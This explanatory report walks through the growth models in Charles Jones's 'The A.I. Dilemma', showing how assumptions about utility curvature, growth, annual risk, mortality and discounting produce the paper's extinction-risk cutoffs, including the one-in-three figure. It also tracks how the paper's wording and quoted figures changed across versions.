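# How much extinction risk growth models say society should accept from AI, and how those figures were quoted

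## What a tolerable-risk figure measures

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones, models a society that can use AI to grow much richer, at some risk of killing everyone. Under one set of assumptions, that society does best by accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction. The final version of the paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

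Jones calculated how much extinction risk the benefits of AI would be worth if his assumptions held. He supposed that AI would carry a 1 percent risk of extinction in each year of use, tried 2 percent as an alternative, and described both values as "completely made up". A reader who sees the resulting figure on its own is likely to mistake it for a prediction, because many of the percentages that people attach to AI and extinction are predictions. Researchers and executives give these numbers, called p(doom) in the field's slang, to say how likely they think extinction is.

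In this report, a *tolerable risk* is the probability of extinction that is worth accepting for a stated benefit, according to a model. A *forecast risk* is someone's estimate of how likely AI is to cause extinction.

A surgeon tells a patient with a painful hip that 2 in 100 patients like her die from the operation, which is a forecast. Given how bad the pain is, she decides she would accept a risk of up to 10 in 100, which is what she will tolerate. She has the operation because 2 is less than 10. If the surgeon had said 20 in 100, she would have refused, but her limit would still have been 10, because it reflects her pain and how much she values the rest of her life. A newspaper that reported her limit as "patient sees 10 percent chance of dying in surgery" would have mistaken it for a forecast. A tolerable-risk model can include a forecast as an assumption, as with Jones's 1 percent,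 but running the model does not test whether that forecast is correct.

### Expected utility and the curve of wellbeing

To work out how much risk a whole society should tolerate, economists usually use expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person who lives through it. To find the expected utility of a gamble, an economist multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The gamble with the higher total counts as better. In Jones's models, an imaginary planner does this calculation on behalf of everyone, and a person's utility in any year depends only on consumption, which is roughly what that person spends on goods and services.

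The answer depends heavily on how utility rises with consumption. Under *log utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and wellbeing has no upper limit. Going from $40,000 to $80,000 a year adds as much wellbeing as going from $80,000 to $160,000. An extra dollar therefore does half as much good when consumption is twice as high.

Log utility belongs to a family of functions that economists call *CRRA*, for constant relative risk aversion. The name means that a person dislikes a gamble over, say, a tenth of her consumption equally whether she is rich or poor. A single number, γ (gamma), sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. Log utility is the case γ = 1. With γ = 2, a doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, and with γ = 3 to an eighth. Jones writes the family as

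u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1,

where c is consumption and ū is a constant.

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, and economists call the utility function bounded. With γ = 2, the formula reduces to ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is set to 1, the amount subtracted is 1 today, a half after consumption doubles once, and a quarter after it doubles twice. Each doubling halves the remaining distance to ū, but no finite amount of consumption reaches it. Log utility has no ceiling because every doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

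### Why death counts as zero

Evaluating a gamble that risks extinction also requires a utility for being dead. Jones sets it at zero, which is much like choosing where to put the zero on a thermometer. Rosen (1988) set out the reasoning in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*. Suppose that being alive with consumption c has utility a(c) and being dead has some utility M. Subtracting M from both gives death a utility of zero without changing how any gambles between life and death are ranked. The utility of being alive becomes a(c) − M, the amount by which life is better than death, and as Rosen put it, "only the difference matters".

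The level of utility while alive now matters, and the standard functions give the wrong level without the constant ū. With γ = 2 and no constant, utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so a planner using that function would prefer extinction to any standard of living. Adding a positive ū makes utility positive when consumption is high enough.

Economists can usually ignore the constant, because choices between goods depend only on how much an extra dollar adds to utility. Hall and Jones explained why life-and-death choices are different in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, a 2007 study of why Americans spend a growing share of income on medicine. How much a person will pay for another year of life depends on how good the whole year is. Many earlier papers left out the constant, so they had to limit their numerical work to values of γ below 1.

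When γ is above 1, ū both makes life worth living and is the upper limit on how good life can get. Its size has to come from evidence on what people will give up to stay alive.

### The value of a year of life

That evidence comes from small risks. *Valuation of Health Risks* gives the example of a population of 10,000 in which five people a year die of a certain cancer, and a screening programme would reduce that to four. If the average person would pay $100 for the programme, the population would pay $1 million in total to prevent one death, without knowing whose. Economists call that $1 million the value of a statistical life. It is the sum of many small payments for small reductions in risk, which is how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it to the public.

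Jones starts from a value of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American who might live another 40 years. Dividing one by the other gives $250,000 for each year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption (6.25 before rounding). In symbols, the ratio is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c),

where u(c) is the utility of being alive for a year, u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar, and dividing by both u′(c) and c turns the result into years of consumption.

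Setting this ratio to 6 determines the constant ū. If today's consumption is 1, today's utility is 6 whatever γ is, so ū is 6 under log utility, 7 with γ = 2 and 6.5 with γ = 3. The last two values are ceilings on utility, and *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary for non-economists on an effective altruism forum, highlights how low they are. With γ = 2, a person whose utility is 6 today can never get past 7.

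The figure of 6 is rough. Dividing by 40 counts a year at age 79 the same as a year at age 40. The $10 million is also lower than some official values. The US Department of Transportation lists $13.2 million for 2023, the year of Jones's working paper, and $14.2 million for 2025. With $13.2 million and the same $40,000 of consumption, a year of life would be worth a little over eight years' consumption. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) gives a lower ratio, with an illustration in which a life-year is worth a bit more than four times annual income, or upwards of $180,000 for a man earning $45,000. That ratio also includes the value of free time, so it is not fully comparable with Jones's, but four to eight seems a fair range.

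### A gamble on doubled consumption

A simple gamble shows how these parts produce a number. The gamble and its arithmetic are not from Jones's paper, but the utility functions and the starting value of 6 are. Suppose a society can adopt a technology that will either permanently double everyone's consumption or kill everyone on the first day. How high can the chance of death be before the society should refuse?

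Refusing keeps utility at 6. Under log utility, adopting raises it to 6 + 0.69 = 6.69 for people who survive and reduces it to zero for those who die. If p is the chance of extinction, adopting is at least as good as refusing when (1 − p) × 6.69 is 6 or more. The highest acceptable p is therefore 1 − 6/6.69, or about 10.4 percent. With γ = 2, survivors' utility is 7 − 1/2 = 6.5, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 − 6/6.5, or about 7.7 percent.

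A *risk cutoff* is the highest one-time risk at which adopting AI is no worse than refusing it. Population size does not affect the cutoff, because everyone faces the same odds and the same possible benefit. Jones's figure of one in three comes from a slightly different calculation, in which society also chooses how long to keep running the risk.

The same sum with larger prizes gives these cutoffs:

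| Consumption for survivors | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 times | 43.4% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | anything below 100% | 14.3% (1 in 7) | 7.7% (1 in 13) |

If consumption doubles, the choice of γ makes a modest difference to the risk society accepts. For a hundredfold gain, society accepts about three times as much risk under log utility (γ = 1) as it does with γ = 2. If consumption becomes infinite, society with γ = 2 accepts at most a 1 in 7 risk of extinction, because survivors would gain only one point of utility and extinction would lose six. Under log utility, it accepts any risk short of certain extinction, because the utility gain is infinite.

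This affects how much to trust a large tolerable risk. Economists estimate γ from ordinary behaviour, such as how people invest, how much they work and how they spread spending over time. No one has observed people choosing between their present life and one with a hundred times the consumption, so the entries far down the table depend on the shape of the curve at consumption levels for which there are no data.

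Estimates of γ disagree even for ordinary behaviour. Jones reviewed them in a 2013 draft of *Life and Growth*, an earlier paper on growth and safety, and judged γ above 1 to be reasonable, with values above 1.5 common in work on asset prices and labour supply. He reported that Costa and Kahn (2004) and Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2000) found the value of life rising about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of around 2. But he also listed work by Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio (2003) and by Gruber (2006) that would fit a γ below 1, and a meta-analysis by Viscusi and Aldy (2003) in which the value of life rises more slowly than income. On balance, his review leans away from log utility, though not decisively.

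Placing a higher value on a year of life also lowers the cutoffs, because people have more to lose. If a year of life is worth 8.25 years of consumption, as the Transportation figure for 2023 implies, the log-utility cutoff for a doubling falls from 10.4 to 7.8 percent. If it is worth 4 years, the cutoff rises to 14.8 percent.

The method also includes the judgment that a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. This is because the planner only adds up what individuals gain and lose, and each person faces a one-in-ten chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that giving weight to this feeling could lower the cutoffs.

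### Where the method comes from

All of these methods predate 2023, and economists developed most of them to study medicine and safety. Rosen studied what a person would pay to reduce the risk of dying at a given age. Murphy and Topel, who also set the utility of death at zero, used the approach to value medical progress, and estimated that a permanent 1 percent fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans. Jones has said that his interest came partly from a question the economist William Nordhaus liked to ask colleagues, which was whether they would rather have the health care of 2000 with the average income of 1900, or the reverse. Nordhaus concluded that the two options were worth about the same.

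Hall and Jones argued that as people get richer, another car or television adds less to their well-being, while another year of life keeps its full value, so a richer society should spend a larger share of its income on staying alive. They projected that the best share to spend on health would exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century.

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, then asked what this implies for technologies that can kill. The 2013 draft opens with a model that Jones calls "Russian roulette". Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by some percentage, but it has a small chance of causing a disaster that kills the generation that tried it. Research is worth doing as long as

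growth from a new idea > (chance of disaster ÷ chance of no disaster) × value of a year of life.

If a year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption, an idea that raises consumption by 10 percent justifies a risk of about 1.6 percent. As consumption grows, the value of a year of life grows relative to it, and the risk that a generation should accept shrinks. With γ above 1, generations eventually become rich enough that they should stop taking the risk. Jones found that the same holds for log utility, but later, because the value of life rises slowly. In 2016, he therefore used these functions to argue that safety might be a good reason for slower growth. The AI paper keeps the functions and the trade-off, but weighs the risk against a far larger gain.

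## Jones's one-in-three result, step by step

The first model in Jones's AI paper contains one decision, which is how long to run AI. While AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces an annual risk of extinction, δ (delta). When society switches AI off, both the growth and the danger stop. If T is the number of years for which AI runs, consumption ends up at

c = c₀ × e^(gT),

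where c₀ is consumption today, and the probability that humanity survives is

S(T) = e^(−δT).

The number e, about 2.718, appears because Jones compounds growth and risk continuously instead of once a year. This hardly affects the risk, since 40 years at 1 percent a year leave a 67 percent chance of survival either way. It affects growth more, because 40 years at 10 percent a year multiply consumption by 55 with continuous compounding and by 45 with annual compounding.

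Jones simplifies further by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society picks a value of T, and either everyone dies immediately or the survivors consume the higher amount every year from then on. Because the gains are immediate even when T is 40 years, T works more as a measure of how much growth and risk society accepts than as a length of time. If society sets T to zero, consumption stays at today's level forever. The model therefore leaves out the growth of about 2 percent a year that the United States has had for the past 150 years without advanced AI.

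The planner chooses T to make expected utility as high as possible:

EU = e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ.

N is the number of people, and ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which sets how much less the planner values wellbeing further in the future. Dividing a constant yearly utility by ρ gives its discounted total over an endless future. Neither N nor ρ affects the best choice of T. Population size cancels out, as it did in the gamble on doubled consumption, and a higher ρ reduces the gain and the loss by the same proportion. So the planner only has to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by a survivor's yearly utility.

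### When to switch AI off

To find the best T, Jones compares the cost and the benefit of running AI a little longer. One more year raises consumption by the fraction g. Each extra dollar adds u′(c) to utility, so the year's growth adds g × c × u′(c). The same year carries a chance δ of losing u(c), which is everything a survivor has. The extra year is worthwhile as long as

δ × u(c) ≤ g × c × u′(c).

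Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) turns the left side into v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Society should therefore run AI until consumption reaches a level c* at which

v(c*) = g/δ.

Jones calls g/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk, the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. With 10 percent growth and 1 percent annual risk, it is 10. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, and this value rises as people get richer. The planner runs AI until the value reaches 10. If a year of life is already worth more than g/δ years of consumption, the planner never switches AI on.

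### From 6 to 10 under log utility

Under log utility, v(c) equals utility itself. With today's consumption set to 1, both are 6 + log c, where log is the natural logarithm. For v(c) to rise from 6 to 10, log c must rise by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If consumption grows at 10 percent a year, log c rises by 0.1 each year, so this takes 40 years. With an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. The total risk of extinction is therefore 33 percent, which is Jones's one in three.

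Each year of AI adds 0.1 to a survivor's utility, however rich people already are. Each year also carries the same 1 percent risk of extinction, but the expected loss from that risk grows as people have more to lose. In the first year, the expected loss is 1 percent of the starting utility of 6, or 0.06, so the planner goes ahead. After 10 years, utility has reached 7, and the expected loss from another year is 0.07. After 40 years, utility is 10, and the expected loss is 0.1, which equals the gain, so the planner stops.

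A 55-fold increase would raise annual US consumption per person from $40,000 to about $2.2 million. Jones compares this with the roughly 18-fold rise in US income per person since 1870 and with today's living standards in the US, which are around 50 times higher than in the least developed countries.

The result depends little, if at all, on Jones's assumption in this model that all the growth and danger arrive at once. If they arrived year by year, the stopping point would still be 40 years, because each extra year would still add the same growth and the same danger. The gamble would be worth less at the outset, though, because people would have to wait for the gains.

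The one-in-three figure is an *optimal risk*, the total risk society runs if it uses AI for exactly as long as doing so raises expected welfare.

### The full table

Jones ran the calculation for three values of γ and two values of the annual risk, keeping growth at 10 percent and the value of a year of life at 6. He expressed consumption as a multiple of today's level.

| γ | Consumption, δ = 1% | Years of AI, δ = 1% | Total risk, δ = 1% | Consumption, δ = 2% | Years of AI, δ = 2% | Total risk, δ = 2% |
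|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 54.60 | 40.0 | 33% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 2, society stops after four and a half years, when average consumption is around $63,000. The first year of AI adds 0.1 to utility, as in the log case, but each further 10 percent of consumption adds less than the one before. By the time consumption is 57 percent higher, another year of AI adds only 0.064. The risk in that year lowers expected utility by the same amount, so society stops. Under the rule, the value of a year of life still has to rise from 6 to 10, but it rises linearly with consumption when γ = 2 and with the square of consumption when γ = 3, rather than with the logarithm.

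At 2 percent annual risk, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society never starts using AI. A first year of AI would add 0.1 to utility, but the risk would lower expected utility by 2 percent of 6, or 0.12. The choice of γ doesn't affect this decision, because Jones sets up all three utility functions to agree at today's consumption, and they diverge only as people get richer.

Jones writes that the range of uncertainty about AI "surely includes both" of his made-up annual risks. Under log utility, someone who doesn't know whether the annual risk is 1 or 2 percent cannot tell whether to run AI for the equivalent of 40 years or shut it down today. Jones presents this sensitivity as the paper's first main finding. The second is the drop from 33 to 4 percent when γ goes from 1 to 2.

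### How far the figure moves

The figures from here to the end of the next two subsections are not in Jones's paper, unless the text credits them to him, but they follow from his equations. In the log case, the best number of years is T = (g/δ − 6)/g. Multiplying by δ and putting the result into the survival formula gives

total risk = 1 − e^(−(1 − 6δ/g)),

or zero if δ is more than a sixth of g. With growth at 10 percent, the formula gives the following:

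| Annual risk δ | Years of AI | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A safer AI leads to a higher total risk, because each year of use is less dangerous and the planner therefore uses it for longer. If the annual risk is half of what Jones assumed, society runs AI three and a half times as long and ends up with a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the annual risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63 percent. The planner is still better off with the safer AI. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much danger a society will tolerate, since a society with the same preferences would accept no risk if AI carried a 2 percent annual risk, but a 50 percent chance of extinction if the annual risk were 0.5 percent.

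In the first row, consumption rises to 1.2 million times today's level, or $48 billion a year for every person alive. The planner accepts a 50 percent risk for this gain only because, under log utility, the last doubling, from $24 billion to $48 billion, adds as much utility as the first.

With γ = 2, the total barely changes with the annual risk. It peaks at about 5.4 percent, when growth is around 17 times the annual risk, and falls towards zero if AI is much safer or much more dangerous than that. With γ = 3, it peaks at about 2.9 percent. So if γ is 2 or more and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the total in this model is small for any combination of growth and annual risk. Unlike the one-in-three figure, these low figures don't depend much on the made-up annual risk.

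The result is most sensitive to γ, especially near 1. With Jones's other numbers unchanged, the total extinction risk is 20 percent at γ = 1.1 and 8 percent at γ = 1.5. Jones concentrates on γ of 1 and above, but the equations also work below 1, where some of the estimates he reviewed in 2013 would put it. At γ = 0.9, the value of a year of life rises towards 10 years of consumption without reaching it, so the planner never has a reason to stop and extinction eventually becomes certain. A change of 0.1 in γ therefore moves the answer from one in three to either one in five or certainty, and economists cannot measure γ nearly that precisely.

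Growth and annual risk affect total risk only through their ratio, so halving the growth rate has the same effect as doubling the annual risk. If annual risk is 1 percent, total risk is 22 percent with 8 percent growth. With 5 percent growth, which is still two and a half times the American average, society never runs AI. Jones says that by choosing 10 percent growth he is giving AI "the benefit of the doubt". He estimates that in a common type of growth model, where progress depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, 10 percent growth would require that number to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. AI might make this possible by doing the research itself.

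The result also depends on the value of a year of life, though less strongly. If a year of life is worth 8.25 years of consumption, as the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 implies, the total risk falls from 33 to 16 percent. If it is worth 4, the total risk rises to 45 percent.

For the same reason, the one-in-three figure applies to an average American. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption means more to them. Under log utility with his other numbers, someone who consumes $4,000 a year would want AI to run until the total risk reached 47 percent, while someone who consumes $400,000 would want to stop at 16 percent. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the average American would refuse AI outright, but the poorer person would still accept it up to a total risk of 23 percent. A planner choosing for the whole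 world would have to settle that disagreement, but Jones's first model includes only people with average American consumption.

### The best risk and the break-even risk

The most extinction risk that society should accept in the model is higher than one in three, though a reader may take that figure as the limit. Survivors of the 55-fold increase have a utility of 10, compared with 6 today, so the gamble is at least as good as refusing whenever the chance of survival is 60 percent or more. The break-even risk, or risk cutoff, for that increase is therefore 40 percent. The planner stops at 33 percent because running AI for longer would leave people worse off than stopping there, though still better off than never starting.

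The next table shows how expected utility changes as the planner runs the AI for longer, assuming log utility, 10 percent growth and 1 percent annual extinction risk. The last column gives the guaranteed level of consumption that would be worth as much as the gamble.

| Years of AI | Survivors' consumption | Total risk | Expected utility | Equally good certain consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 1 |
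| 10 | 2.7 | 9.5% | 6.33 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 18% | 6.55 | 1.73 |
| 30 | 20 | 26% | 6.67 | 1.95 |
| 40 | 55 | 33% | 6.70 | 2.02 |
| 50 | 148 | 39% | 6.67 | 1.96 |
| 60 | 403 | 45% | 6.59 | 1.80 |
| 95 | 13,000 | 61% | 5.99 | 0.99 |

The best gamble available in Jones's model offers a 55-fold increase in consumption, but it is worth only as much as a guaranteed doubling because the risk of extinction offsets most of the gain. At 2 percent growth, U.S. consumption would double in about 35 years without AI, although Jones's model has no ordinary growth and assumes the gains from AI arrive immediately.

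Expected utility also changes very little around the peak. Stopping after 30 years instead of 40 lowers the total risk to 26 percent and reduces expected utility only slightly, since the gamble is still worth a 1.95-fold increase. Going on to 50 years raises the risk to 39 percent, with a similarly small loss. The optimum in the model is 33 percent, but risks of one in four and two in five are nearly as good. That is a wide range for a decision about whether everyone dies, and a reader would not guess it from the single figure.

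In the bottom row, using AI for 95 years carries a total risk of 61 percent and is about as good as never starting. So under the same assumptions and preferences, the acceptable risk could be 33, 40 or 61 percent, depending on the question. Jones's 33 percent is the total risk society runs if it uses AI for the best length of time.

With γ = 2, the numbers are closer together. The optimal risk is 4.4 percent before rounding, the break-even risk for the same 57 percent gain is 5.7 percent, and the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed increase in consumption of about 9 percent.

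### Safety and delay

The planner in this model can only choose how long to run AI at a fixed annual risk. Jones says in his conclusion that he leaves out two obvious alternatives, investing in making AI safer and delaying its use until the risk is lower. He adds that there may come a point where the risk cannot go any lower, and that calculations like his apply then. On that reading, the one-in-three figure applies to a society that has already done what it can about safety, and is of little use in deciding whether a society at an earlier stage should go ahead.

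If safety research cut the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and society still planned to run AI for only 40 years, the total risk would fall from 33 to 18 percent. By Jones's equations, the gamble would then be worth as much as a guaranteed ninefold increase in consumption, instead of a guaranteed doubling. A planner who discounts the future at 2 percent a year would be willing to wait more than 50 years for that improvement, living at today's standard in the meantime. The halving is an invented example, and nobody knows how much a decade of research would reduce the risk. But it suggests that a planner with log utility, who looks reckless in Jones's table, could be very patient if waiting made AI safer.

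Jones cites a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that if some of the damage a transformative technology could do is irreversible, society may do best to adopt it later. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, the forum summary of Jones's paper, adds an extension in which society can pause before using AI. Its results changed after publication. According to a note from August 2025, an error in the code had produced the wrong pauses, and pausing is best in some cases once the error is corrected.

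### From lecture to journal

Jones had the result by 26 May 2023, when he lectured at Princeton. The summary by Markus' Academy (2023), which hosted the lecture, includes the 40 years, the factor of 55 and the one-third chance of extinction, along with a warning that the result is highly sensitive to risk aversion. A written draft, marked version 0.7, followed on 12 September. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates economists' papers before peer review, issued the working paper in November 2023. Jones released another version through Stanford's business school in April 2024, and American Economic Review: Insights (2024) published the paper in its December issue.

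The numbers in the table above are the same in the September and November versions, but Jones changed some of the wording. He first wrote, in more than one passage, that under log utility society would run AI "for 40 years". By November, one of those passages read "for the equivalent of 40 years", which is better because no time passes in the model. He also rewrote his explanation of what society loses from a year of danger, without changing the equation.

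The September introduction also said that models with bounded utility are cautious about extinction, even when AI makes people infinitely rich. The November introduction says this of models in which γ is at least 2. The later claim is easier to defend, because a ceiling on utility makes a planner cautious only if the ceiling is low. With γ = 1.01, utility is 6 today and has a ceiling of 106, and the first model still gives a total risk of 31 percent.

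The abstract of *The AI Dilemma* became slightly more tentative between September and November. The November version has experts "worry" rather than "note" that AI entails existential risk, and it changes "including human extinction" to "even possibly human extinction". The journal abstract differs from the November version only in punctuation. The headline number also seems unchanged in the journal article. Jones (2025) summarised that article in his August 2025 slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, and again gave 33 percent for log utility, although he now described the danger as a one-time chance that AI kills everyone.

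None of these abstracts contains the one-in-three figure. It first appears in the paper's introduction, where Jones links it to log utility and "large consumption gains". The growth rate, the annual risk and the value of a year of life appear several pages later, with the calculation. A reader who stops after the introduction therefore learns only one of the five assumptions behind the figure.

### The five conditions of the figure

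The one-in-three figure holds under five conditions. A writer who repeats it can keep or drop each of them.

1. People have log utility. A writer can keep this condition without the jargon, for example by explaining that more cautious people would accept a far smaller risk. With γ = 2, the figure is 4 percent.
2. AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year. Mentioning the 55-fold gain preserves most of this condition, because it tells readers how large the prize is. A phrase like "faster growth" does not, since at 5 percent the planner refuses AI.
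3. The risk of extinction is 1 percent in each year of use. A careful retelling gives the number and makes clear that Jones assumed it. At 2 percent a year, society accepts no risk at all.
4. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. This is the least conspicuous of the five, and leaving it out is less likely to mislead, but values between 4 and 8.25 move the total between 45 and 16 percent.
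5. The planner can neither buy safety nor wait. Without this condition, a reader could take the figure as an argument for going ahead now, when Jones's calculation leaves out the option of making AI safer first.

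## The other cutoffs in the same paper, from 1 percent to above 90 percent

The model behind the one-in-three figure has no ordinary growth or medical progress, and it needs a made-up annual risk. Later in *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones builds a second model that changes all three. Society chooses once between adopting AI permanently and never using it. If it adopts AI, humanity faces the whole risk of extinction on the first day and, if it survives, gets faster growth forever and perhaps longer lives. If it refuses, consumption still grows by 2 percent a year.

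Jones again writes the danger as δ, but here δ is a one-time probability of extinction, and he does not assume a value for it. He solves for the risk cutoff. The planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in every future year, with and without AI, and the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

The planner discounts future years but gives a year more weight if more people are alive to enjoy it. If ρ is the discount rate, b the birth rate and m the death rate, the weight on future years shrinks at a rate of ρ − b + m, which Jones calls the effective discount rate. He sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, so the rate without AI is 2 percent a year. Nobody ages in the model, so a 1 percent chance of dying each year gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and halving that chance gives 200.

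The November 2023 working paper has these cutoffs, again with a year of life worth 6 years of consumption:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

### Why 35 percent is not the one-in-three figure

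The 35 percent in the top row is the risk at which adopting AI is no better than never having it. The comparable number in the simpler model is the break-even risk of 40 percent. The one-in-three result is close to 35 percent, but it is an optimal risk, at which the gamble is still clearly better than refusing. Jones says that the 35 percent confirms what he found with the simpler model, and it does confirm that a planner with nearly logarithmic utility accepts very large risks.

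The two figures also depend on different assumptions, and they happen to be close only because of the numbers chosen. The one-in-three figure depends on the made-up annual risk and not on discounting. The 35 percent figure doesn't depend on any assumption about how dangerous AI is, but by Jones's formula it would be 28 percent at an effective discount rate of 3 percent and 47 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

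### Infinite consumption

The right-hand columns describe a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite. Jones assumes this happens on the day of adoption. With γ = 2, the cutoff can be worked out by hand.

If people who refuse AI stayed at today's consumption, the cutoff would be 1/7, as in the earlier gamble. But here they also get richer, so the distance between their utility and its ceiling, 1/c, shrinks by 2 percent a year. The weight on future years shrinks by another 2 percent a year. The weighted distance therefore shrinks by 4 percent a year instead of 2, which halves its total over all future years. Ordinary growth would have delivered half of the singularity's benefit anyway, just more slowly, so the cutoff is

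1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1 percent.

Growth of 10 percent a year gives a cutoff of 4.9 percent, and going from that to infinite consumption adds only about two percentage points. With γ = 1.01, the same change adds 58 points because the ceiling on utility is much higher. If γ is 1 or less, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones calls "unappealing".

Ordinary growth also changes the result in the simpler model. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, the forum summary of Jones's paper, adds 2 percent growth after society switches AI off and spreads the risk over time. With γ = 1.01, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. At an annual risk of 1 percent, the total risk falls from 31 to 14 percent.

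### Longer lives

Halving mortality raises the cutoffs in the cautious rows far more than infinite consumption does. With 10 percent growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29.0 percent when γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when γ = 3. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. In these rows, extra consumption adds little to a rich person's utility, but an extra year of life adds a whole year of utility, and extinction takes away those same years.

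At an effective discount rate of 2 percent, a constant level of wellbeing that lasts forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50, times its yearly value. If mortality falls by half a percentage point, the rate falls to 1.5 percent and the multiple rises to about 67. The planner would accept a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent, for the lower mortality alone, whatever the value of γ. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points when γ is 2 or 3.

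The 29 percent cutoff also depends little on the value of a year of life. It becomes 31 percent if a year is worth 4 years of consumption instead of 6, and 28 percent if a year is worth 8.25, because a higher value raises both what people gain from longer lives and what they lose from extinction.

Jones's low figures for γ of 2 or more therefore hold only if AI makes people richer without lengthening their lives. He thinks an AI that could produce 10 percent growth would surely reduce mortality too, and points to its use in protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images. His guess that mortality would fall is reasonable, but he chose the halving as an example, without an estimate to support it.

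Jones also assumes that without AI, consumption keeps rising by 2 percent a year but mortality stays at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate after 50 years anyway, AI would add less, and his equations would give a cutoff of 20 percent instead of 29 percent for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth.

### Giving the future more weight

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about future generations is more careful about extinction only if AI leaves mortality unchanged.

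He lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which reduces the effective discount rate without AI from 2 to 0.55 percent. For a singularity with no mortality gains, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent when γ = 3. The cutoffs fall because the future counts for more, so extinction would lose more, and ordinary growth would make most of that future rich even without AI. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective rate does.

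If AI also halves mortality, the cutoffs rise to 91.2 percent for γ = 2 and 91.0 percent for γ = 3. A cautious planner who would refuse a 1 percent risk of extinction for infinite wealth alone would therefore accept a 90 percent risk if people also lived twice as long.

This happens because Jones chose a discount rate that falls almost to zero when mortality halves. The effective rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it, so a constant level of wellbeing is worth 11 times as much with AI. A gain of that size justifies a risk of 1 − 1/11, or 91 percent. Other discount rates give very different answers, as the table below shows for a singularity with γ = 3. The rows for 2 and 0.55 percent are Jones's, and the others follow from his formula.

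| Effective discount rate without AI | Cutoff, mortality unchanged | Cutoff, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 26.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| 0.6% | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| 0.55% | 0.9% | 91.0% |
| 0.51% | 0.9% | 98.1% |

So "above 90 percent" is only one possible answer to how much risk longer lives are worth. The cutoff falls to 84 percent if the planner discounts the future slightly more, and rises to 98 percent if the planner discounts it slightly less.

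### More people or longer lives

The planner in this model is a total utilitarian, who thinks a world with twice as many equally happy people is twice as good. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, more are alive to have children, and the population grows half a percentage point faster every year. After a thousand years, it is almost 150 times as large as it would have been. The planner counts these extra people as a benefit of AI.

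harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the role of population plain by replacing births minus deaths with a single number for population growth. Mortality has no other role in Jones's formula. An AI that raised the birth rate by half a point, without adding a day to anyone's life, would therefore have exactly the same cutoff as one that halved mortality.

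Jones saw part of this problem and added an example to show that it "is not important". In it, the same number of people, N, are born each year whatever happens. Each lives for a fixed number of years, LE, and the planner does not discount. Welfare is then

(1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c).

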